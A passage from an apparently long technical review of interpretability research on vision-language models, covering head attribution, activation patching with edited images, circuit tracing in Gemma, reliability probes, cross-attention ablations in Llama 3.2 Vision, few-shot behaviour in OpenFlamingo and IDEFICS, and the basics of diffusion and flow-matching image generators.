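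Disabling one head at a time didn't work. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit in 80% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore disabled many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x is 1 if a head can read the image normally and 0 if the researchers have replaced its image keys and values with averages. They rescale the logit so that it is 0 when every head is disabled and 1 when none are. Each head's θ is its estimated contribution.

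Suppose that only two heads matter and either is enough by itself. The logit is 0 with both disabled and 1 otherwise, so disabling one head at a time makes it look as if neither matters. The best linear fit to all four combinations gives each head a θ of 0.5, which reflects the contribution of both. The fit isn't perfect, because it predicts 0.75 with one head working and 1.25 with both.

In the real models, the linear fit explained more than 77% of the variation on average. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and a model used similar heads for similar kinds of object, even when the picture was a sketch or clip art. It took many more heads to remove the answer than to restore it, especially in larger models, which suggests they have many spare heads.

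A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how strongly it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, early-layer heads attend strongly to the image but contribute little. Attention maps are therefore a poor way to choose which heads to study.

Kim and colleagues also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about the route. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they let image information reach only the marker that opens the model's reply and the colon after it. This preserved 97.7% of the logit that the most important heads produced, so the route through the question words hardly seemed to matter. Both groups tested this model, so the difference probably comes from the questions. In a question about a door, the model could gather information about the door at the word "door", but "What is the main object in the image?" names nothing in the picture. Running head attribution on Zhang and colleagues'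 questions would test this explanation.

### The trouble with changing a picture

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in only one respect, which is much harder to arrange with photographs than with words. To study how a model represents the colour of a red car, a researcher needs an otherwise identical photograph with a green car, and usually no such photograph exists.

Some researchers add noise to the whole image instead. This destroys the car's colour along with the car, the road and every sign that the input is an ordinary photograph. If patching a layer restores the answer "red", the layer may carry the colour, or the patch may just be making the rest of the network work normally again.

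Blanking only the car, or replacing its vectors with averages as Neo and colleagues did, leaves the road unchanged. Their random baseline shows that replacement itself does little harm. But blanking removes the car's colour, shape and presence together, so a layer that only detects whether there is a car can look like one that represents its colour. And if the model can guess the object from its surroundings, blanking has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the object's patches.

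Using a similar photograph keeps the input realistic, but the background changes as well. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to having an image generator redraw the whole picture. In V-SEAM, they edit only the relevant part:

1. GPT-4o changes one concept in a question, for example turning "red" into "green", and a person checks the result.
2. A segmentation program finds the exact outline of the object inside a labelled box.
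3. An image editor repaints that area to match the changed question.
4. A person inspects the picture. About 10% failed because the edit hadn't worked or had changed something else.
5. The researchers keep the example only if the model answers correctly on the original and wrongly on the edited image.

They drew on a sample of 12,647 questions and patched LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on the examples that passed these checks. Both models combined image and text mostly in layers 6 to 15, earlier for objects than for attributes such as colour or for relations between objects.

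Semantic editing gives the clearest comparison of these methods, but it can also mislead. An edit may leave traces, such as the red reflection of a car that is now green, and the model may respond to those. Patching also finds only what differs between the two images. The layers that recognise a car do the same work in both runs, so they score close to zero even if the answer depends on them. Wang and colleagues also dropped the examples in which the edit didn't change the answer, so their results don't show how often the models ignore the edited region.

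They also used the original images to look for heads that help or harm accuracy. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, but this was measured on the same questions used to choose the heads. The gain was only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on the three parts of POPE, a separate test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image.

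Wang and colleagues count InstructBLIP as a cross-attention model, but its cross-attention is in the bridge module. The language model itself receives image vectors in its prompt, so these results don't show how a Flamingo-style model works.

### Tracing a circuit in Gemma

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, Google's 34-layer prompt-token model, to find out which concepts it uses between input and output. The model's encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 vectors. Unlike LLaVA's image vectors, these can attend to one another in both directions, and the graphs had to account for that.

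Yang and colleagues first trained a transcoder for each feed-forward layer, with about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 could be active at any position. The training data consisted of 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned images and 72,000 images with questions. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors. Transcoders trained on this mixture reproduced their layers better than ones trained only on text, with the largest difference in the middle layers. However, each kind of transcoder was tested on its own kind of data, so differences between the tests may explain some of the gap.

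Next, they built a graph for each prompt, with fixed attention weights and extra nodes for the transcoders' errors. After pruning, a graph usually had fewer than 2,000 features. Analyzing a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one processor.

Yang and colleagues then had to name the features, which was the slowest part. For text, they could read the words that activated a feature most. For images, they used the encoder's attention to estimate which part of the picture each of the 256 vectors came from, but the resulting maps sometimes highlighted no relevant area. Analysing about 1,000 features took 20 processor hours.

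When the general collection of images wasn't enough, the researchers added 20 to 100 related images from the internet, such as 30 pictures of sea otters. The added images made features easier to name but also made mistakes more likely. A feature for wet fur could look like a sea otter feature if most of the wet animals in the collection are sea otters.

People then grouped features that seemed to do the same job and added up the contributions between groups, which produced a small circuit that a person can follow. In the circuit for a picture of Mars, a general "planet" feature leads to more specific ones, and finally to one that responds to both the word and the planet's appearance. Features that combine word and appearance appeared only from around layer 20. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

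Finally, Yang and colleagues intervened on features, changing a feature's strength from z to a chosen value v by adding (v − z) times the feature's direction to the residual stream. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and switched on the features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to ones about Earth.

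This is good evidence that those features can control the answer in that example. It doesn't show how often such interventions work, because Yang and colleagues judged examples by eye and didn't report a success rate. They also ran all the interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, so the original Gemma might respond differently.

Their most interesting case is a mistake in which Gemma, shown a hand with six fingers, answered that there were five. The graph contained a path from the image through features for the look of a hand and the number five, but no feature for six. The logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as "7" or "1". Gemma appears to recognise a hand and recall how many fingers hands usually have, without counting the ones in the image.

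The graph doesn't show why the model misses the extra finger. The encoder may not pass on information about it, or the language model may receive that information and not use it. Yang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because features for groups of three objects appear in a graph for an addition problem. A probe trained to tell five-fingered from six-fingered hands, using only the 256 image vectors, would help to decide. If the probe failed, the encoder would be the likelier cause.

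### Grounding, hallucination and reliability

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders on the same Gemma model, with 40,960 features per layer. They used the transcoders to find the image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In their examples, this lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. They report no average over a test set, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

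As a control, they paired images with unrelated questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the patches that the transcoders ranked highest had almost no effect. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because removing any patches should make little difference when the question has nothing to do with the image. The graphs for these questions also had few links from the image to the answer, which is more informative.

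They also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination, meaning an answer that the picture doesn't support. They took 150 of Gemma's answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had judged to be hallucinated, and measured five properties of each answer's graph, including the average distance in the prompt between connected positions. A simple classifier using these properties reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.68 is too low for practical use, and it is uncertain because only 50 of the answers were correct. Differences in answer length could also explain part of the result, since longer answers allow longer distances.

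Only 4 of the 40,960 transcoder features were active for just one word, and about half were active for between 21 and 100 words. This is a strict test, since a feature for redness should respond to both "red" and "scarlet". But Damianos and colleagues conclude that the features rarely have a single meaning. A graph with one label per feature therefore makes the computation look simpler than it is.

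In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) examined which internal signals show that a model's answer is likely to be right. Across 3,090 examples from three models, the correlation between correctness and how sharply attention focused on one part of the image was almost exactly zero, although many people assume that sharp focus makes a model more trustworthy. Attention still mattered, because hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

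Other signals did better on 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in the picture. These are the AUC scores:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Lead of the correct word in the logit lens | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
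| Probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The logit-lens signal requires knowing the correct answer, so it can help explain errors but can't be used to predict them in use. The probe can predict them in a single pass through the model, but its performance depends heavily on the layer. A linear probe on LLaVA's final layer scored only 0.620. Across four benchmarks, the probe beat the model's own confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons, so it isn't a general solution.

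Mann and colleagues also claim that LLaVA concentrates this information in a few neurons, while the other two models spread it out. The evidence for this is weak. Disabling five neurons in LLaVA lowered accuracy on 200 questions by 2 percentage points, a difference of four answers.

### What moves to a cross-attention model

The reliability probe needs the fewest changes. Researchers can train it on the residual stream at the last word of the prompt, which exists in both designs. They need correct and incorrect answers from the new model, and they have to choose the layer again. Mann and colleagues name Llama 3.2 Vision among the models they would test next. (They use the term "cross-attention" for the ordinary attention that words pay to image positions, so their current results don't cover Flamingo's design.)

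Semantic editing transfers easily to Flamingo-style models because it changes the image before the model processes it. Researchers who patch the residual stream in these models also have to control the image vectors that enter at later layers.

Replacing an object's vectors with averages should work on Llama 3.2 Vision, because most of its vectors each correspond to one image patch. In the original Flamingo, researchers have to make the replacement in the encoder's grid, before the resampler.

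Attention knockout needs more care in a cross-attention layer because the softmax covers only image vectors. Setting all their scores to minus infinity makes it divide zero by zero, so a researcher who wants to block the whole image has to set the layer's output to zero instead. Blocking only the vectors for one object, such as a car, is possible, but all the attention goes to the rest of the picture, which may have more influence than before. Replacing keys and values with averages, as Kim and colleagues did, keeps the softmax defined and should disturb the other weights less. Their head attribution could then run on the cross-attention heads with few other changes.

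The logit lens still works at text positions, but there are no image positions to apply it to, so it won't produce a map of words over the picture like the one for the sweater. That would require training a separate translation from image vectors to words.

Circuit tracing needs the most new work. The inserted feed-forward layers need their own transcoders, and every link from an image vector has to include the cross-attention weight and the gate. A larger problem is that many of the features in Gemma's graphs are active at image positions inside the language model, and a Flamingo-style model has no such positions. To trace an answer back to something like the look of a hand, researchers would also have to train sparse autoencoders or transcoders on the vision encoder and the resampler, then connect the resulting features to the words through every cross-attention layer.

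## What has been found inside Flamingo-style models themselves?

The Flamingo paper reported the first measurement from inside a Flamingo-style model. During training of Flamingo-3B, the gates at every depth grew quickly in absolute value from zero, so the model seems to make some use of all the inserted layers. The gates also tended to be larger in deeper layers.

This doesn't show that the deeper layers matter more, because the values that the gates multiply may also vary in size with depth. The residual stream also usually grows as it passes through a transformer, so a late layer may need a larger gate to shift the stream by the same proportion. Even a large addition to the stream has no effect on the answer if no later layer uses it. The best evidence about which layers matter comes from switching them off in Llama 3.2 Vision.

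### Switching off cross-attention layers

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues looked for the layers where a language model needs the image. They studied six prompt-token models and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision.

In the prompt-token models, they compared two interventions over a chosen range of layers. Attention knockout blocks attention between the image and the words. Layer skipping does the same, but also copies the image vectors unchanged from the start of the range to the end, so those layers do not process the image. They tested both on 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with scores scaled so that 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches the model without the image.

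Skipping the first six layers left every model above 0.9. Performance fell to chance only when the skipped range reached about halfway through the network. But when Palacios and colleagues skipped a few early layers for ordinary text, performance on language tasks collapsed. They suggest that early layers assemble words from pieces of words, a step image vectors don't need.

In layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a newer relative of LLaVA, knockout did no harm, but skipping did a lot. Those layers must therefore change the image vectors in ways that matter later, before the model starts using them to process the words. In a Flamingo-style model, the language model never updates the image vectors, so any such preparation has to happen in the vision encoder or the module that connects it to the language model.

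Llama 3.2 Vision is therefore a useful test of whether the middle layers still matter when the image enters by cross-attention. It also resembles the original Flamingo in that Meta, according to Palacios and colleagues, never updated the language model's weights during multimodal training. Meta first trained the vision parts with Llama 3.1, then swapped in the chat version and trained the vision parts again, so the chat version is the right text-only baseline for the released model.

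Palacios and colleagues kept the cross-attention layers within one range of the network and switched off the others, then did the reverse. They used up to 5,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The scores are percentages of the full model's score:

| Cross-attention layers kept | Four multiple-choice benchmarks | GQA and VQAv2 | CV-Bench | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within layers 10 to 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
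| Outside layers 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Within layers 15 to 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Outside layers 15 to 65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The multiple-choice benchmarks are MME, SEED-Bench, and the English and Chinese versions of MMBench. The last row leaves out both versions of MMBench, so its first and last figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

The number of layers in each group doesn't explain the difference. Every fifth of the model's 100 layers is a cross-attention layer, which makes 20. The paper doesn't list their positions, but if its numbering covers all 100 layers, 11 cross-attention layers lie between layers 10 and 65 and 9 lie outside. For the range from 15 to 65, 10 lie inside and 10 outside.

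The outer layers alone probably contribute much less than the 39.5% score suggests, because a model can answer some questions without seeing the image. The paper doesn't report a no-image score for Llama, but five of the prompt-token models keep between 45% and 52% of their full scores without an image, on average across the same seven benchmarks. If Llama is similar, its outer cross-attention layers contribute nothing useful by themselves. They may even reduce performance, since they receive a residual stream that lacks everything the middle layers normally add.

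The 103.5% is also hard to interpret. It comes entirely from the multiple-choice benchmarks, and the average for the other three is 96.8%. The outer layers may slightly interfere with multiple-choice answers, but the format of those answers could also be responsible. The full Llama model scores zero on POPE, a test of yes/no questions on which all the prompt-token models score above 80. Llama is very unlikely to be that bad at recognising objects, so the scoring program probably failed to parse its answers. A change that made Llama's answers easier to parse could raise its score on other benchmarks without improving its vision.

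The middle layers had a larger advantage on benchmarks that depend more on the image. This would be expected if these layers supply the visual information, but it also partly follows from how the benchmarks differ, because it matters little which layers supply that information when a question can be answered without the image.

The experiment also locates the important layers only roughly. The range from 10 to 65 covers more than half the network, and a few of the 11 cross-attention layers in that range might account for most of the effect. Switching off one layer at a time might not identify them, because other layers could compensate. The method that Kim and colleagues used for heads, which disables many combinations and fits a contribution to each head, would suit a model with only 20 cross-attention layers.

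Palacios and colleagues also tried training only the middle layers of two prompt-token models. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, compared with 93.7% for training only the other 21 layers. For the OneVision model, the figures were 100.4% and 98.0%. Training the middle layers worked better in both models, but training only the outer layers still gave most of the full performance. These results are therefore weaker evidence that the middle layers are important than the results of switching off cross-attention in Llama.

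### Early, middle or late?

Researchers disagree about which layers of a vision-language model bring images and text together. According to Palacios and colleagues, some studies find that visual and textual concepts match in the early layers, and one finds that they match from the very first layer. Others describe a shared representation of meaning in the middle layers. Work with sparse autoencoders and circuits finds that visual and textual concepts gradually become similar and match best in late layers.

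Much of the disagreement seems to come from measuring different things. Palacios and colleagues' own measurements on a single model, the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, point to quite different depths:

| Measurement in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers |
|---|---|
| Removing the image from five neighbouring layers does the most damage | Around 8 |
| Vectors at the last word group most clearly by what the image shows | 12 |
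| A linear probe at the last word does about as well as the full model | About 14 |
| Vectors at image positions are most similar to those of a caption | 18 to 32 |

The last row uses a measure called information imbalance, which checks whether two sets of vectors have the same neighbours. Suppose there are 3,000 images, each with a caption. For each image, the researcher finds the other image with the closest vector, then ranks all the captions by their distance from the first image's caption and notes where the second image's caption comes. Let r be that rank:

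imbalance = 2 × (average r) / 3,000

If images and captions are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,500 and the imbalance is 1. If the neighbours always match, the imbalance is close to 0. Palacios and colleagues compute the imbalance from image to caption and from caption to image, and average the two.

For LLaVA's image positions, the imbalance is 0.33 in the middle layers and 0.14 in the late ones (average ranks of about 495 and 210), so image and text are more similar in the late layers. LLaVA's answers can't depend on this late similarity, because removing the image from the last layers has no effect on them. The late similarity was also just as strong before visual instruction tuning, with an imbalance of 0.13. The tuning mainly affected the middle layers, where the imbalance fell from 0.47 to 0.33.

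The position in the prompt also matters. Palacios and colleagues found that at the last word of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, the vectors for the image and caption versions matched best in roughly layers 6 to 13. This fits the knockout results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that information moves from the image to the question in the lower and middle layers. Neo and colleagues decoded words from image positions in later layers, which fits the late similarity there.

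These differences in method probably don't explain everything, because the models also differ. The most damaging window to remove is centred near layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but near layer 16 in the 36-layer OneVision model. Image vectors could also resemble text from the first layer on without the model using that resemblance until later. The studies that find an early match and the experiments that find early layers unnecessary would then both be right.

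The language model in a Flamingo-style model has no image positions, so researchers can't study how vectors at those positions gradually come to resemble words. They can still ask when the text positions take in visual information and when they hold enough of it for the model to answer. The Llama experiment roughly answers the first question, and probing the last word after each cross-attention layer would help answer the second.

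### The same image vectors in every layer

Cross-attention layers can differ greatly in importance even if they attend to the same parts of the image. Lee and colleagues recorded the cross-attention weights of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on an image that the model encodes as 1,601 vectors. Most of the attention went to a small group of vectors, which was nearly the same for every word of the prompt and changed little from one cross-attention layer to the next.

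They used this pattern to reduce the model's computation. In the first cross-attention layer, each head selects the vectors that receive the most attention from the prompt. The model keeps every vector that at least one head selected and drops the rest before the later cross-attention layers. When each head selected 5% of the vectors, between 14% and 21% remained, depending on the benchmark. If the 32 heads had selected vectors at random, about 80% would have remained, so their selections overlap substantially.

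These are the results for the 11-billion-parameter model:

| Image vectors kept after the first cross-attention layer | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,686 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 47–62%, by attention | 72.1 | 1,683 | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| 37–49%, by attention | 71.4 | 1,669 | 45.3 | 88.3 |
| 27–35%, by attention | 69.8 | 1,676 | 39.3 | 84.9 |
| 14–21%, by attention | 62.3 | 1,586 | 33.0 | 83.5 |
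| 50%, every second vector | 71.8 | 1,628 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| 50%, at random | 67.0 | 1,537 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

Dropping about half the vectors hardly affects either model's scores. With about half its vectors left, the larger model's SEED-Bench score fell from 76.3 to 75.4, and its scores on the other three benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly. Dropping more vectors lowers scores most on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. With about a quarter of its vectors left, the smaller model's MMVP score fell from 46.7 to 39.3, while its MME score hardly changed. Vectors that get little attention may therefore still carry fine details.

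These results don't show that the model relies only on the vectors it attends to most. Keeping every second vector, regardless of attention, worked nearly as well on SEED-Bench and MMVP. Neighbouring vectors probably contain much of the same information, so a model can lose many of them as long as the rest cover the whole image. The trimmed vectors had also contributed to the first cross-attention layer before they were removed.

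Some vectors may attract attention in every layer for reasons mostly unrelated to their content. The vectors Llama attends to most might include some like LLaVA's registers, which Neo and colleagues could replace with almost no effect. Trimming tests only the least attended vectors, so a researcher could check this by replacing the most attended ones with averages and seeing whether the answers change.

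### Do the examples in a prompt work through their images?

A Flamingo-style model given captioned photographs as few-shot examples could learn from how each caption relates to its photograph, or it could imitate the captions alone.

In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) tested how much OpenFlamingo relies on the images in its prompt, using three question-answering datasets and one captioning dataset. When they removed the images from the examples or replaced them with blank white ones, the model kept most of its performance. Removing the image the model was asked about lowered performance by up to 50% on question answering and almost 100% on captioning.

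Changes to the text of the examples mattered much more. Replacing the answers with random words reduced scores to nearly zero, and mismatching the questions also lowered them substantially. But a wrong answer had little effect if it was a plausible answer to the same question. If an example asks how many books there are and the picture shows three, the answer "5" still indicates that the model should respond with a number.

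Chen and colleagues suggest that Flamingo's mask is partly responsible, because it lets earlier images influence the answer only indirectly, through the text. They compared the final layer's vectors with and without the example images and found a cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, of about 90%. This fits their explanation but is fairly weak evidence, because vectors in a residual stream often share a large common part, and a small difference can be enough to change the answer. They also saw similar behaviour in Qwen-VL, which doesn't use this design, so the mask can't be the whole explanation. The training data may also contribute.

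Experiments on IDEFICS show that example images matter for some tasks. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) gave the 9-billion-parameter version 16 examples at a time, removed or shuffled their images or questions, and averaged the results over three runs.

On question answering, their results agree with those of Chen and colleagues. Removing or shuffling the images lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, while removing the questions lowered them by 3.5 points and shuffling the questions by 9.5. In classification, by contrast, the images were important, because a label such as "dog" gives the model very little information without its picture. With the images removed, 16 examples improved accuracy by only 0.47 points over no examples, and results were about as poor with shuffled images. In captioning, the text of the examples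 raised scores by 31 points on average, and their images added another 20.

Chen and colleagues count IDEFICS among the models that have the mask, so the classification result also shows that the indirect route through the text evidently works for classification. The model may have little use for that route in question answering, because the example questions and answers already show what to do. A direct test of the route would be to patch the residual stream at one example's label, using values from a run where that example has a different image, and see whether the final answer changes.

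Users can also often improve results by picking examples whose images or questions resemble the new one. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues compared this with a weighted vote among the examples' labels, which doesn't use IDEFICS. Each label's score is the sum of e^S over the examples that have it, where S is an example's CLIP similarity to the new input, and the label with the highest score wins. On classification, IDEFICS with similar examples did no better than the vote. Removing or shuffling the images of these examples made no significant difference, but replacing their answers with random ones made results much worse. The benefit of similar examples therefore seems to come mostly from putting likely answers in the prompt.

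IDEFICS also copied the last example more than the others. On question answering, excluding yes/no answers, its output exactly matched the last example's answer 12% of the time. Such matches were less common when the most similar example came first instead of last, but the bias toward recent examples remained. Studies of few-shot learning in these models therefore need a baseline that only copies answers.

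Both groups had to use open models. OpenFlamingo gains less from examples than DeepMind's Flamingo does, so Flamingo may make better use of the images in those examples.

### Heads for spatial relations

Few-shot prompts can also help locate the parts of a model that represent a task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used them to find attention heads in OpenFlamingo-4B that carry information about relations such as "above" and "left of". It also applied the method to Qwen3-VL-4B, a prompt-token model.

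Each artificial image in the main experiment shows six objects, including a reference object with four others placed above, below, left and right of it. A prompt contains four example images, each with the name of the reference object and the name of, say, the object above it. The relation never appears in words. The model then gets a fifth image and the name of its reference object, and has to name the object in the same relation to it.

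The search for the heads has four steps:

1. Record the output of every head at the last word of many prompts for one relation, and average it.
2. Make prompts whose four examples each show a different relation, so they don't indicate which one to use.
3. On these prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their averages. The sum is called a function vector.

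Finally, the researchers add the function vector to the residual stream at the last word of a prompt with no examples. If accuracy improves, the vector has replaced some of what the examples provide. The most effective heads were in the middle layers, and adding the vector around layer 19 worked best on the artificial images. Accuracy peaked with about 6 to 12 heads and fell with more.

Fu and colleagues conclude that a small set of attention heads carries knowledge of visual relations. Their results are fairly convincing for Qwen3-VL. The researchers also trained each vector on 1,000 questions with the model's weights fixed. On images with objects that hadn't appeared in training, the trained vectors raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 72.2%, compared with 21.3% when the prompt included four examples.

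The evidence from OpenFlamingo is much weaker, because the model can hardly do the task. With four examples, it answered 9.7% of the questions about artificial images correctly. On new objects, accuracy was 9.4% with examples in the prompt, 11% with the original function vectors and 13.6% with the adjusted ones. All of these results are below the 20% expected from naming one of the five other objects in the picture at random. OpenFlamingo did better on photographs of relations such as "holding" and "riding", where four examples raised its accuracy from 21.8% to 41.1%, but a model can often guess those answers from the kind of object.

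OpenFlamingo's four vectors are also nearly the same, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.96, while Qwen3-VL's range from −0.02 to 0.56. A vector that only meant "name another object in this picture" would be similar for all four relations and could still help with each. The small differences between OpenFlamingo's vectors might still represent spatial direction. One test would be to add the "left" vector to questions about "above". If it worked as well as the "above" vector, the vectors would mostly represent the form of the task.

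The same doubt applies to combined relations. For "above left", Fu and colleagues mixed the four vectors according to how well each predicted the answer in one solved example. OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 8.1% with four examples and rose to 16.8% with the mixed vector. But if the four vectors are almost identical, any mixture of them is almost the same vector, so the improvement doesn't show that the model combines "above" with "left".

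*Attention in Space* (2026) classifies attention heads by function in several models, including the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. Spatial heads, which handle position and relations between objects, were scarcer than heads for other functions. However, the researchers found more spatial heads in both Llama and Qwen2.5-VL-3B when they separated recognizing objects from answering questions about where the objects are. The count therefore depends partly on how the researchers ask the question, and a low count doesn't prove that a model lacks spatial heads.

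## How does a diffusion model turn noise into an image, and what does that break?

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that developers have added to images, and it makes new images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images, and most later image generators build on its version of the method.

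### Learning to predict noise

Let x_0 be a clean image, written as a long list of numbers, and let "noise" be a list of the same length drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The spoiled image at noise level t is

x_t = √A_t · x_0 + √(1 − A_t) · noise

A_t is close to 1 when there is hardly any noise and close to 0 when the input is nearly all noise. At A_t = 0.25, the network's input x_t is 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise. The squares of these two weights add up to 1, which keeps the numbers in x_t at about the same overall size.

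Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels. On their schedule, A_t reaches 0.25 at about level 370, and at level 1,000 only 0.6% of the image is left in the mixture.

For each training example, the software picks a picture and a noise level at random and mixes them by the formula. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Training minimises

loss = average of (noise − predicted noise)²

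For example, suppose a pixel has a true value of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a noise value of −1. At A_t = 0.25, the network receives 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 = −0.47. If it predicts −0.9 for the noise, the squared error for this pixel is 0.1² = 0.01. The target is all the noise in the picture, not just the small amount that separates level t from the level below it (*Generative Models*, 2026).

In theory, the loss should weight each noise level differently. Ho and colleagues got much better images by dropping the weights, which puts relatively more emphasis on very noisy inputs. On a standard set of small photographs, FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

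### Removing the noise in steps

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture, because rearranging the first formula gives

clean estimate = (x_t − √(1 − A_t) · predicted noise) / √A_t

For the pixel above, the estimate is 0.63 instead of 0.8. A single pass like this doesn't produce a finished image, because many different pictures could have led to the same noisy input, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the network minimizes its loss by predicting their average. If a very noisy input could equally well be a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the best estimate is a blur of both.

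The sampler, the program that runs the network, therefore moves only a short way towards the estimate and then runs the network again. In the original version, it also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Two runs match exactly only if they share both the starting noise and this fresh noise, which researchers usually ensure by fixing the random seed.

Large features appear first and details last. Ho and colleagues showed this by saving partly denoised faces at various noise levels and completing each one several times with different noise. Completions of the same very noisy face shared only large-scale features, while completions of the same nearly clean face differed only in fine detail.

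The network has no memory between steps. Apart from the prompt and the settings, one step passes only x_t to the next, so copying x_t from one run into another transfers everything that the earlier steps did. Within a single step, interpretability researchers may not find such a simple way to transfer everything computed so far.

The size of a change in the predicted noise, however, is a poor measure of its importance. In the pixel example, an error of 0.1 in the noise became an error of 0.17 in the clean estimate. The multiplier is √(1 − A_t) / √A_t, which is 1.7 at A_t = 0.25, about 0.1 at A_t = 0.99, and about 157 at the noisiest level of Ho and colleagues' schedule. A researcher who compares one attention head's effect across steps should say whether it was measured on the predicted noise or on the clean estimate, since the steps can rank differently on each.

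Many recent models use flow matching instead. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, uses a form of it called rectified flow. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, gives the equations. Time runs the other way, from 0 for noise to 1 for the image, and the mixture is a straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

The network predicts the velocity, which is the image minus the noise. At each step, the sampler adds the predicted velocity times the length of the step. It adds no fresh noise, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise. The estimate of the clean image is x_t + (1 − t) · velocity. Since 1 − t is never more than 1, an error in the predicted velocity is never larger in the estimate. FLUX still works in steps, and Greenberg's own test images took 50, so his claim that this approach removes the need for repeated denoising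 overstates the difference.

### Compression and text

Running a large network dozens of times on every pixel would be slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) avoided this by first training an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a "latent" and a decoder that restores it. Most of the information in a digital image describes detail that people can't see, so the latent can be much smaller than the image and the restored version can still look the same. The diffusion model works only on latents, and the decoder turns the final one into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion and FLUX work this way.

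FLUX's autoencoder reduces the height and width of an image by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers at each place in the smaller grid. A 512 × 512 image with 786,432 colour values becomes a latent of 65,536 numbers. Because of this compression, some faults arise outside the denoising network. If a model produces illegible small print, the decoder may be unable to render print of that size. Passing a photograph of small print through the autoencoder alone would show whether the print stays legible.

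A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors before denoising begins. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, with its weights frozen. FLUX uses CLIP for a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, and Google's language model T5 for one vector per token, up to 512. The encoders run once, and every denoising step receives the same text vectors. If part of the prompt is missing from the image, the encoder may have lost it before denoising began, just as Flamingo's resampler may lose part of an image.

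### The U-Net and its shortcuts

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net as the denoising network. Its first half shrinks the latent in stages, from a 64 × 64 grid to 8 × 8, and its second half enlarges it again. The small grid makes it easier to combine information from distant parts of the picture, but it loses fine detail. Shortcuts therefore carry the values from each stage of the first half directly to the stage of the same size in the second half.

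Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention layers at several stages to bring in the prompt. The queries come from positions in the image and the keys and values come from the text vectors, the reverse of Flamingo. Each position spreads its attention over the words of the prompt, so researchers can draw the attention weights for one word as a map over the image.

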